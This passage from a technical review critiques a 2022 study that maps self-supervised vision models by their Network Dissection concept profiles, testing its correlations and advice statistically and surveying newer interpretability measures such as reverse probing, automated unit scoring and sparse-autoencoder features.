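| Many-shot classification | ImageNet and 11 other datasets, including aircraft, cars, textures (DTD) and scenes | Train a linear classifier on the network's outputs | 12 |
| Few-shot classification | Crop diseases, satellite images, skin lesions (ISIC) and chest X-rays | Average the outputs for a few labelled images of each class, then give new images the class with the nearest average | 12 |
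| Object detection | Pascal VOC | Train a detector to draw boxes around objects | 6 |
| Surface normals | NYUv2, photographs of rooms | Predict which way the surface at each pixel faces | 1 |

The few-shot tests used 5, 20 or 50 labelled images per class (the 2022 preprint lists 10 instead of 20). For detection, AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 50%, while AP75 requires 75%. AP averages the results over thresholds from 50% to 95%, so AP and AP75 depend more on precise boxes than AP50 does. Ericsson and colleagues measured all three with the network frozen and again after fine-tuning.

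"Frozen" is misleading for detection, because they still retrained the last residual block, which contains the layer that Dissect labelled. So even in the frozen test, the detector didn't use the units in the model's profile as they were when labelled.

### The correlations and the advice

The discussion in *Inter-model Interpretability* describes the correlations by their direction:

| Task | Correlation with the axes | What the task is said to need |
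|---|---|---|
| Many-shot classification | Negative with the first | Abstract detectors or simple shape detectors |
| Aircraft and cars | Stronger with the second | A balance of abstract detectors |
| Few-shot classification | Negative with the second | Abstract detectors or simple pattern detectors |
| Skin lesions | Weakly positive with the first | Simple pattern detectors |
| Detection, AP50 | Negative with the first | Abstract detectors |
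| Detection, AP and AP75 | Positive with the second and third | Varied, simple shape detectors |
| Surface normals | Weak with all three | Features that Dissect misses, such as edges or depth |

The correlation with the second axis is presumably negative for aircraft and cars, because SwAV, DeepCluster-v2 and BYOL have the highest scores there and are all low on that axis.

Mustapha and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the map is enough to decide whether it suits a task. They favour models low on both axes for classifying images like ImageNet's, and models high on the first axis and low on the second for skin lesions. For object detection, they recommend training methods that produce many simple shape detectors, and name MoCo-v2 and InfoMin because of their large unit counts.

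We can compare the detection advice with the scores themselves. SwAV is included because it has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the self-supervised models:

| Model | AP, frozen | AP75, frozen | AP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 54.2 | 60.0 | 44.7 |
| InfoMin | 53.5 | 59.0 | 44.9 |
| SwAV | 50.7 | 54.1 | 52.1 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 51.4 |
| BYOL | 53.3 | 58.4 | 54.9 |

MoCo-v2 and InfoMin rank second and third of the 13 self-supervised models when the network is frozen, well ahead of SwAV, but they are the two worst after fine-tuning. Mustapha and colleagues say that shape detectors matter less with fine-tuning, but someone who followed the advice and then fine-tuned MoCo-v2 would score 10 points lower than with BYOL.

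SimCLR-v2 is a bigger problem for their explanation. It has the best frozen detection scores and the best surface normal estimates, but hardly any labelled units, so its success can't come from shape detectors that Dissect found. It could have so few labelled units because its input images were wrongly scaled. Ericsson and colleagues normalised image colours for most models, but not for the two SimCLR models, which take unnormalised images. The labelling code may have normalised the images for every model.

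### How many correlations would appear by chance

SeLa-v1 has no borrowed scores, which leaves 13 self-supervised models. With that many models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.55 to pass the usual 5% significance test. A measured correlation of 0.6 would pass, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be almost zero or very strong.

The 31 scores and three axes also give 93 correlations to test, and we should expect 93 × 0.05 = 4.65 of them to pass the 5% threshold by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be over 99%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.82.

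The 93 correlations are far from independent, though. Across the 13 models, the correlation between frozen accuracy on aircraft and on cars is 0.97, calculated from Ericsson and colleagues' results. An axis that happens to correlate with one will almost certainly correlate with the other. The few-shot scores overlap even more obviously, since each dataset appears three times.

This overlap doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes them appear in groups. Most random maps would have few or none, and some would have a dozen. A consistent result across many classification datasets is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

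### Testing the whole pattern at once

A permutation test takes the overlap into account:

1. Shuffle the model names on the map, but keep all 31 scores of each model together. SwAV's scores might then belong to MoCo-v1's position.
2. Recalculate the 93 correlations. Record how many are stronger than 0.55, and how strong the strongest is.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.

Suppose the real map has 14 correlations above 0.55. If more than 5% of the shuffled maps have at least 14, the pattern could easily be chance. To judge a single correlation, we can use the threshold that the strongest correlation exceeds in only 5% of the shuffled maps. This threshold will probably be below the 0.82 from Bonferroni's correction, which ignores the overlap between scores.

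This test still treats the models as unrelated. SeLa-v2, DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV all used a batch size of 4,096, a projection head and multiple crops of each image, and no other model used multiple crops. These three may be close on the map and have similar scores only because they were trained in similar ways.

Even a correlation that passes doesn't show that concepts cause the difference in performance. InsDis, MoCo-v1 and PIRL, which are high on the first axis, trained for 200 epochs (full runs through the training images), while the four self-supervised models known to be in the low cluster A trained for 400 to 1,000. The negative correlation between the first axis and many-shot accuracy might arise mainly because models learn more when they train for longer.

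A similar problem arises with ImageNet accuracy, which Ericsson and colleagues found to be strongly correlated with many-shot accuracy on other datasets. We can use a partial correlation to ask whether an axis *x* tells us anything about a score *y* that ImageNet accuracy *z* doesn't:

*r*<sub>*xy*·*z*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*xy*</sub> − *r*<sub>*xz*</sub>*r*<sub>*yz*</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>*xz*</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>*yz*</sub>²))

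Suppose an axis of the map has a correlation of −0.7 with accuracy on food photographs and −0.8 with ImageNet accuracy, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.85. The partial correlation between the axis and food accuracy, controlling for ImageNet accuracy, is only −0.06, so the axis would add almost nothing to a prediction based on ImageNet accuracy.

### Predicting models that were left out

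The most direct test is to predict a model's score from the map without using that score. Mustapha and colleagues instead drew performance over the map by averaging the scores of the five models nearest each point, so the average at a model's own position includes its own score. Five models are also more than a third of those with borrowed scores, so the picture would look smooth even if position and performance were unrelated.

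We can run a rough version of the test with the ten models that have published scores and a known cluster: five in A, three in B and two in C. For each model, the prediction is the average score of the others in its cluster. The rival prediction is a straight line fitted to the ImageNet accuracy of the other nine. We can measure success as

1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is a model's real score, *ŷ* is its predicted score and *ȳ* is the average score of the other nine. The result is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 if we could have done as well by always guessing the average, and negative if the predictions are worse than that. The results, calculated from Ericsson and colleagues' scores, are:

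| Score to predict | From the cluster | From ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 many-shot datasets, frozen | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Detection AP, frozen | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Surface normals, mean error | −0.85 | −0.03 |

This puts the map at a disadvantage, because clusters contain less information than coordinates. Cluster C also contains only MoCo-v2 and PCL-v1, so each is predicted from the other alone. Without those two, both methods reach 0.88 on the many-shot average, so the division between A and B is associated with classification accuracy. But it adds nothing to ImageNet accuracy as a predictor, because every model in A has a much higher ImageNet accuracy than every model in B.

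The clusters don't predict performance in the other two rows, where a better predictor would be valuable because ImageNet accuracy fails too. SeLa-v2 and DeepCluster-v2 are both in cluster A, but for surface normals SeLa-v2 has the largest average error of all the models, at 39.6 degrees, and DeepCluster-v2 has the second smallest, at 30.2 degrees.

A proper version would use all three coordinates and refit the map each time without either version of the method in question.

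### Whether distant models complement each other

If two models detect different concepts, combining them might give better predictions than either alone. Mustapha and colleagues tested whether models that are far apart on the map benefit more from being combined. They paired the models, and for each image added up the two models' predicted probabilities, giving more weight to the more accurate model. If *m*<sub>1</sub> has accuracy *a* and *m*<sub>2</sub> has a lower accuracy *b*, the combined prediction for image *x* is

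*E*(*x*) = (0.5 + |*a* − *b*|) *m*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + (0.5 − |*a* − *b*|) *m*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)

For example, accuracies of 0.78 and 0.74 give weights of 0.54 and 0.46. The gain is the pair's accuracy minus the better model's accuracy, so it is negative if adding the weaker model lowers accuracy.

They ran the experiment on three datasets and compared the gains with the map by eye:

| Dataset | Pairs that gained | Pairs that did not |
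|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | Most among InsDis, MoCo-v1, PCL-v1 and PCL-v2; also the supervised network with some of these, and SwAV with DeepCluster-v2 | SwAV or DeepCluster-v2 with any other model |
| Aircraft | Most in pairs with SeLa-v2 or PCL-v2; also the supervised network with InsDis, PIRL or MoCo-v1, and other models within their own groups | No clear group |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | PCL-v1 or SeLa-v1 with InsDis, PIRL or MoCo-v1 | Almost all others |

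These pairs include both distant models and neighbours. On Caltech101, the gains came from combining models in B with models in C. On textures, SwAV and DeepCluster-v2 gained only from each other, although they are in the same cluster. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that distant models don't necessarily complement each other, and call for a richer method than Dissect. They suggest that Caltech101 is so similar to ImageNet that most of the models already have the features it requires.

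Differences in accuracy may also have hidden an effect of distance. Let *d* be the share of images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. If we could always choose the right one of their two answers, the gain over the better model would be

(*d* − (*a* − *b*)) / 2

Two models that are each 75% accurate, with *d* = 20%, could gain up to 10 points this way. But if their accuracies are 85% and 65%, they could gain only 2 points, even with *d* = 24%. Pairs of equally weak models therefore have the most to gain, and Mustapha and colleagues noticed that most of the models that benefited on DTD had low accuracy. It would be fairer to test whether distance predicts *d* among pairs with similar accuracies.

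There is good reason to expect that differences in training are related to differences in errors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) measured *d* directly and found that it increased as the models' training methods became more different, from networks that differed only in their random starting weights to networks trained on different datasets. The 2022 map may not capture the differences between models that affect their errors.

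How the predictions were combined could also have affected the gains. Adding probabilities works best when a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In Ericsson and colleagues' tests of frozen networks, the average mismatch was 15.7 percentage points for PIRL and 8.3 for SwAV. A simple correction called temperature scaling reduced these to 2.7 and 2.2. Applying it before combining the models would remove one source of misleading gains and losses.

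### A practical test

To be useful for choosing models, the map has to lead to better choices than ImageNet accuracy does. A simple ranking like this can be hard to beat. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, compared a fixed ranking of 11 networks, which was based mainly on size and ignored the task, with specialised scores that estimate how well a pretrained network will do after fine-tuning. On a version of Kendall's tau that gives the best models more weight, the fixed ranking averaged 0.91 over six datasets, while the best of the specialised scores averaged 0.57.

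Including several sizes of the same architecture had also made the specialised scores look better. When Singh and colleagues removed the largest versions, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. The 2022 models are all the same size, but including both v1 and v2 versions creates a similar problem, because almost any sensible method will rank v2 above v1.

ImageNet accuracy predicts performance less reliably on unusual images, which is where the map has the best chance of helping. In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested 46 models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton and recognising individual whales. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the average score on these tasks was 0.55 across all models and 0.42 (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.65) among those with over 75% ImageNet accuracy. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found that the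 ranking of self-supervised models changed substantially even on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

A fair test of the map could work as follows:

1. **Collect new models.** Use ResNet-50 models that played no part in making the map, with one version per method, and add them without changing the axes. If the true correlation between an axis and a score is 0.5, about 29 models are needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 13, the chance is only about 40%.
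2. **Fix the rules in advance.** For each kind of task, use the original models to fit a formula that turns map coordinates into a predicted score. Decide beforehand whether the final network will be frozen or fine-tuned.
3. **Choose new tasks.** They should be difficult enough to separate good models, and the same model shouldn't win all of them. Ericsson and colleagues' semantic segmentation scores, which the 2022 study didn't use, could serve as a first trial with the old models.
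4. **Make the choices.** For each task, pick one model by its position on the map, one by ImageNet accuracy, and one by a formula that uses both.
5. **Measure the loss from each choice.** Subtract the chosen model's score from that of the best available model, and compare the average losses over all the tasks.

For frozen detection on Pascal VOC, choosing MoCo-v2 from the map loses 0.7 points, while choosing SwAV by ImageNet accuracy loses 4.3. With fine-tuning, the losses are 10.2 and 2.8 points, respectively. But this isn't a fair test, because Mustapha and colleagues based their advice on the same detection scores.

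The test should also compare the map with training a linear classifier for each candidate model on a small sample of the target task, which takes little compute. If the classifiers lead to better choices in the same computing time, there is no practical reason to choose a model by the map, even if the map predicts performance better than ImageNet accuracy does.

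## Measuring profiles in vision transformers and by other methods

All the models on the 2022 map are ResNet-50s, but many vision models now in use are transformers. We can label and count single units in a transformer too, but the counts describe it less well. Researchers have since found other ways to measure how interpretable a vision model is, and some could replace unit counts in a concept profile.

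### Why single units are a poor fit

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by letting concepts share units. Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 of a million pixels, half of them on horses and half on keyboards, and each concept covers 20,000 pixels. The IoU with either one is 5,000 / 25,000 = 0.2, so the unit gets one of the two labels and the other concept is missing from the profile. If the mask is split evenly between ten such concepts, each IoU is only 1,000 / 29,000 = 0.034, which is too low for the unit to get a label even though it responds to ten concepts we could name.

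This may be a bigger problem for transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) cites earlier work that found them more polysemantic than convolutional networks. The researchers also compared single neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. They rated 640 examples per layer without knowing which came from neurons and which from features, and had 16 people from outside the field do the same. Both groups found the features significantly easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer.

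A concept can also be spread over many units. The rotation test showed that a network can lose most of its concept detectors this way and still classify almost as accurately. In a transformer, the numbers that a block adds to each token come from a linear step, with no function like ReLU applied to each number separately, so there is no obvious reason why training would line up a concept with one of these numbers.

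Vision transformers have tokens instead of activation maps. A ViT-B, a common size of vision transformer, cuts a standard image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch with 768 numbers. We could treat each of the 768 numbers as a unit and arrange its 196 values in a 14 by 14 grid, which is finer than ResNet-50's 7 by 7 map. Network Dissection would then run almost unchanged. But every token can contain information from the whole image from the first layer onwards, so a high value at one position doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is there.

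Dorszewski and colleagues avoided this problem by using CLIP-Dissect, which needs no masks. They labelled 768 neurons in each of the 12 layers of four transformers, then sorted the resulting 1,450 words into nine categories using two chatbots and some manual correction. This gives a category profile for every layer. Colours dominated the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last, where objects, animals and plants were most common. A ResNet-50 showed much the same progression.

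Labels were also repeated less often in late layers than in early ones. In the supervised transformer, 19 first-layer neurons had the label "green", but most concepts in late layers appeared only once or twice. By comparison, the ResNet-50 that Mustapha and colleagues examined had about nine units per concept. Part of the difference between the two models probably comes from the vocabulary, because units that Dissect would all label "car" can get different labels from a list of 20,000 words.

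Comparing the four transformers by these counts is harder. The supervised model tended to have the largest number of distinct concepts, but this depends on the threshold for keeping a label, which Dorszewski and colleagues set separately for each layer. DINOv2's labels fit better overall, and Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that under a fixed threshold it would have stood out for having more concepts. Their rule for keeping labels also excludes more than half of the neurons, so it can easily miss concepts that are spread over several neurons.

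### Predicting groups of images from concepts

One way around these problems is to ignore units and look at which images a model represents similarly. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, did this in four steps:

1. Run the frozen model on ImageNet's training images and sort the outputs into 1,000 clusters with k-means.
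2. List the concepts in each image. The list includes its ImageNet label and the predictions of other networks for objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.
3. Train a linear model on some of the images to predict the cluster from the concepts.
4. Measure on the remaining images how much the concepts reveal about the cluster.

An ordinary linear probe predicts a concept from the representation, so this method runs in reverse. The quantity in the last step is the mutual information,

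*I* = *H*(cluster) − *H*(cluster | concepts)

where *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty. With four equally large clusters, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If knowing the concepts always narrows the choice to two equally likely clusters, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. Laina and colleagues normalise the result so that a representation whose clusters the concepts predict perfectly would score 100.

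Reverse probing, which predicts a model's clusters from concepts, helps when the clusters correspond to combinations of concepts. Suppose a model puts red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in four separate clusters, but arranges them so that no straight line separates red from blue. A linear probe for colour would do no better than guessing, while the reverse probe could predict all four clusters from colour and shape.

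We saw that these scores rank models differently from linear accuracy on ImageNet. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 models, with the longest training where several versions were available:

| Model | Linear accuracy (%) | Reverse-probing score |
|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2 | 69.4 |
| MoCo-v3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| BYOL | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| OBoW | 73.8 | 71.5 |
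| MoCo-v2 | 71.1 | 69.0 |
| PCL-v2 | 67.6 | 68.9 |

SwAV is almost 8 points more accurate than PCL-v2, but their reverse-probing scores are within 0.1 of each other. Laina and colleagues note that methods with a clustering step, such as PCL, SeLa, DeepCluster-v2 and OBoW, generally score higher than others of similar accuracy. This might be because the test also begins by clustering. But SwAV has a clustering step too and doesn't benefit, so this can't be the whole explanation.

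Dissect gave SimCLR hardly any labels, but judging by the scores, SimCLR clearly groups images by recognisable concepts. After 200 epochs of training, SimCLR scored 63.7 and MoCo-v2 64.8, both well ahead of MoCo-v1 at 55.9, though the gap between SimCLR and MoCo-v2 grew to about 3 points with longer training. SimCLR's nearly empty profile is therefore more likely to come from how it spreads concepts over units, or from a labelling error, than from a lack of concepts.

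Laina and colleagues also measured how much each group of concepts adds when the linear model already knows the ImageNet label. This is the closest their method comes to a category profile:

| Model | ImageNet labels only | Adding objects | Adding scenes | Adding materials | Adding textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| MoCo-v2 | 57.4 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
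| SwAV | 61.9 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| SeLa-v2 | 63.3 | +2.2 | +1.7 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 64.3 | +2.2 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

Materials add most for MoCo-v1, which is also in the 2022 cluster with many material units. This modestly supports the first axis of the map, using a method that doesn't rely on units. But the gains from every group shrink as the ImageNet labels explain more, so the table may mostly show that better models form clusters closer to ImageNet's classes.

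The same concern applies to supervised networks. The supervised ResNet-50 scored 83.2, far above the best self-supervised one, but it had learned to classify the same images by the same labels used in the test. When Laina and colleagues repeated the test for four self-supervised models on scene photographs, the order was nearly the same, with DeepCluster-v2 first and MoCo-v2 last.

Switching DINO from a ResNet-50 to a ViT-B transformer raised its score from 68.7 to 81.5, but its linear accuracy only from 75.3% to 78.2%. So a transformer's representation as a whole can be easier to relate to human concepts even if its individual units are harder to label.

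Mutual information rises with the number of clusters, so scores are comparable only when they are computed with the same number. A concept that no labelling network covers still can't contribute to the score, and the score doesn't show where in the image or the network the model represents a concept.

### Scoring units without human raters

Another approach still examines single units but tests only whether they respond to something consistent. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), an earlier version of the study of 835 models mentioned above, automated a task that researchers had previously given to people. A participant sees images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images activates it more. The task should be easy if the unit responds to something recognisable.

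Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participant with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that other researchers had adjusted to match human judgements. For each new image, they calculate its average similarity to the strongly activating images minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Let Δ<sub>+</sub> be this difference for the correct answer and Δ<sub>−</sub> the difference for the other image. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

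*p* = *σ*(*α*(Δ<sub>+</sub> − Δ<sub>−</sub>))

where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and *α* is a constant fitted to a small sample of human results. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks.

The score agrees well with human ratings. Across nine models that people had already rated, the correlation between the average scores was 0.98. For single units it was 0.80, and noise in the human ratings would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the highest- and lowest-scoring units in two networks on 236 new participants, who found the high-scoring units easy and the low-scoring units hard, as predicted.

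They then scored the units of all 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. Most of the difference between models came from a minority of nearly uninterpretable units.

Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores. The correlation is −0.54 in the figure and −0.5 in the text, so accuracy accounts for only a quarter to a third of the variation in scores between models. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, its score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then fell slowly while its accuracy kept improving.

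This decline may not mean that the units are harder to understand, because the score is higher for units whose most activating images look alike. A unit that responds to the front, side and inside of a car could score lower than one that responds only to wheels, even though we would find both easy to name. More accurate networks could therefore score lower if they have more units for abstract concepts, as Mustapha and colleagues suppose of the models in their cluster A. DreamSim uses features that capture some of an image's meaning, so it might rate an abstract car unit's images as similar, but nobody has tested this for these units.

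The score can't replace a concept profile, since a unit that detects blue and a unit that detects dogs could have the same score. Also, all 835 models had at least been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the results don't describe frozen self-supervised models like those the 2022 study compared.

### A flaw in the matching task

The nine models with human ratings came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), where about 30 people saw each unit. Colin and colleagues suspected that participants could choose correctly without understanding the unit. If all the weakly activating images show corn, for example, a participant can reject the new image with corn without learning what the unit responds to.

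To test this, they replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, in position 25,000 out of 50,000. These reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have been right half the time. They did better for both models:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |
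| Published accuracy minus accuracy with uninformative images | 23 points | 26 points |

The ResNet-50 was ahead in the published ranking, but the transformer is ahead after Colin and colleagues subtract each model's own baseline. That lead disappears if we divide each gain by the largest gain possible, which is 40 points for the ResNet-50 and 46.4 for the transformer. The results are then 57.5% and 56.9%, practically a tie. The safest conclusion is that the published difference is weak evidence of which model is easier to understand. The automated score might have the same flaw, because it also uses the weakly activating images.

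### What people can point to and describe

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They also replaced units with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which converts each token's 768 numbers into 7,680 feature values and sets all but the 38 largest to zero. It then reconstructs the original numbers as closely as it can from those 38. Because there are ten times as many features as original numbers, there is less need for several concepts to share a feature.

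The study used 559 ImageNet photographs of different kinds of things and, for each photograph, the three features that mattered most when a linear classifier identified it. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active. In the localisability task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where the feature should be active. In the other task, they described the feature in words.

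A click's score depends on how the activity at that point ranks among all the pixels in the heatmap, scaled so that a point with average activity scores 50. Suppose average activity is at the 70th percentile and the participant clicks at the 95th. The score is 50 + 50 × (95 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 92. Without this scaling, features that cover much of the image would be easier to hit by luck.

Plausibility measures how well a description fits the photographs, using CLIP, with 0.19 expected by chance. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were. These are the results for the 377 participants who passed the quality checks:

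| Model | Localisability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

The supervised ViT-B did better than all four newer models of its size, both those trained on images paired with text (CLIP and SigLIP) and those trained on images alone (the two DINO models). DINOv2 had the lowest localisability, yet participants were more confident about their descriptions of its features than about any other model's, so looking at a few appealing examples is a poor way to judge a model.

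The size of the gap depends on the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first (73.8), but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) were ahead of ViT-S (69.2). The choice of features may also favour supervised models, because it depends on how much each feature helps to recognise ImageNet classes.

No measure of interpretability correlated significantly with performance at classification, segmentation or telling objects apart. The rank correlation between localisability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, but with six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant in Colin and colleagues' test. An approximate 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from −0.93 to 0.54, so the relation could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. Colin and colleagues call interpretability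 and performance "orthogonal", but six models are too few to show that, and the result is compatible with the decline that Zimmermann and colleagues found.

The best predictor was locality, or how much a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. It correlated at 0.91 with localisability and 0.99 with plausibility. This makes sense, since people can more easily guess what a feature means if it points to one thing. It would also explain why DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 at localisability. The other good predictor was how well a model's similarities between objects match people's broad judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. It correlated at 0.84 with localisability.

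All six significant correlations, out of the 27 that Colin and colleagues report, involve these two properties. We should expect one or two by chance, so six is encouraging, but they aren't independent, because the models rank similarly on all three measures of interpretability. Colin and colleagues also computed locality from the same heatmaps they used to score the clicks. A better test would be to train several models that differ only in how much their objective encourages local features.

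### Building a category profile from sparse-autoencoder features

None of these studies counts concepts as Mustapha and colleagues did. The nearest equivalent is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which describes 200 features per layer by hand in a supervised transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, about 6,600 in all, and groups them into categories. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also compares CLIP with DINOv2, but by looking through the images that most activate each feature. Nobody seems to have counted such features for many models and used PCA to place the models on a map, which would need more than three models.

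Someone who wanted to make one would have to fix several things that Dissect doesn't involve.

A larger dictionary often splits one concept into several features. If "dog" has one feature in a small dictionary and twelve in a large one, while "fur" has one in both, the larger dictionary alone would make the model seem to specialise in objects. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2. Even untrained autoencoders matched human labels better when they were larger, because there were more features to choose from.

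Klotz and colleagues also tested the matches on pairs of photographs that an image generator had edited to differ in one respect. If the edit gives a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast, for example, the features for spotted breasts should switch on. For one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the labels on bird photographs better, up to 2,048 features, but did much worse on the edited pairs. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size. A profile should also be checked with at least one smaller and one larger dictionary.

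The number of active features matters too. With 38 of 7,680 features active on each token, the average feature is active on 0.5% of tokens. Colin and colleagues' dictionary for ViT-S had only 3,840 features, so its average feature is active on 1% of tokens. We saw that doubling the size of a mask changes which concepts a unit can match, so it would be better to give all models the same number of features and the same number of active ones.

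**The random seed.** Training an autoencoder twice on the same model gives two different dictionaries. Colin and colleagues checked how many features had a reasonably close match in a second dictionary, and how much of the variation in the model's activations the first one reconstructed:

| Model | Features with a match | Variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84% | 80% |
| ViT-B | 80% | 72% |
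| SigLIP | 77% | 90% |
| ViT-S | 65% | 71% |
| DINOv3 | 51% | 82% |
| CLIP | 50% | 73% |

Leaving out the features without a match changed a model's localisability by at most 3.3 points. This suggests that averages are fairly reliable, but a profile needs counts for each concept, and about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had no match. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also examines whether features recur across seeds. A profile would also leave out the variation that isn't reconstructed, which is more than a quarter in ViT-B but only a tenth in SigLIP.

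To label each feature, we could compare its grid of token values with the annotated regions in Broden, as in Network Dissection. Since most values are exactly zero, the mask could be every position where the feature is active. Its size would then vary, so a feature that is active on a tenth of all positions could match a very common concept that a fixed-size mask would rule out. Correlation would be a sensible alternative to IoU because it did well in the sanity checks on labelling scores.

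Klotz and colleagues' matching method can match a concept to several features, which accommodates concepts split between them. It starts with the feature that best matches the concept's images, then looks for one that covers the images still missing, and stops when adding another no longer improves the match. Suppose 100 photographs show striped bellies. One feature is active on 60 of them and nowhere else, and another is active on 30 of the remaining 40 and on 10 photographs without stripes. The first feature alone has an F1-score of 0.75, and the two together reach 0.90. We would count "striped belly" as one concept with two features, so that the number of concepts a model detects is measured separately from the number of features that detect each one.

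This would still give us a profile of the concepts in the vocabulary, and the dimensions that models don't share are often hard for people to name. The share of unlabeled features should therefore appear next to the profile.

A practical version could use the same 15 ResNet-50 models as the 2022 map, so that we could compare the two maps, and add transformers afterwards. It would need about five dictionaries per model, or 75 in total, plus dictionaries for untrained networks and some untrained dictionaries to show how many labels appear by chance. Each dictionary would get its own point on the map. If the five points for SwAV are as far from each other as they are from the points for MoCo-v2, we can't use the map to tell the two models apart.
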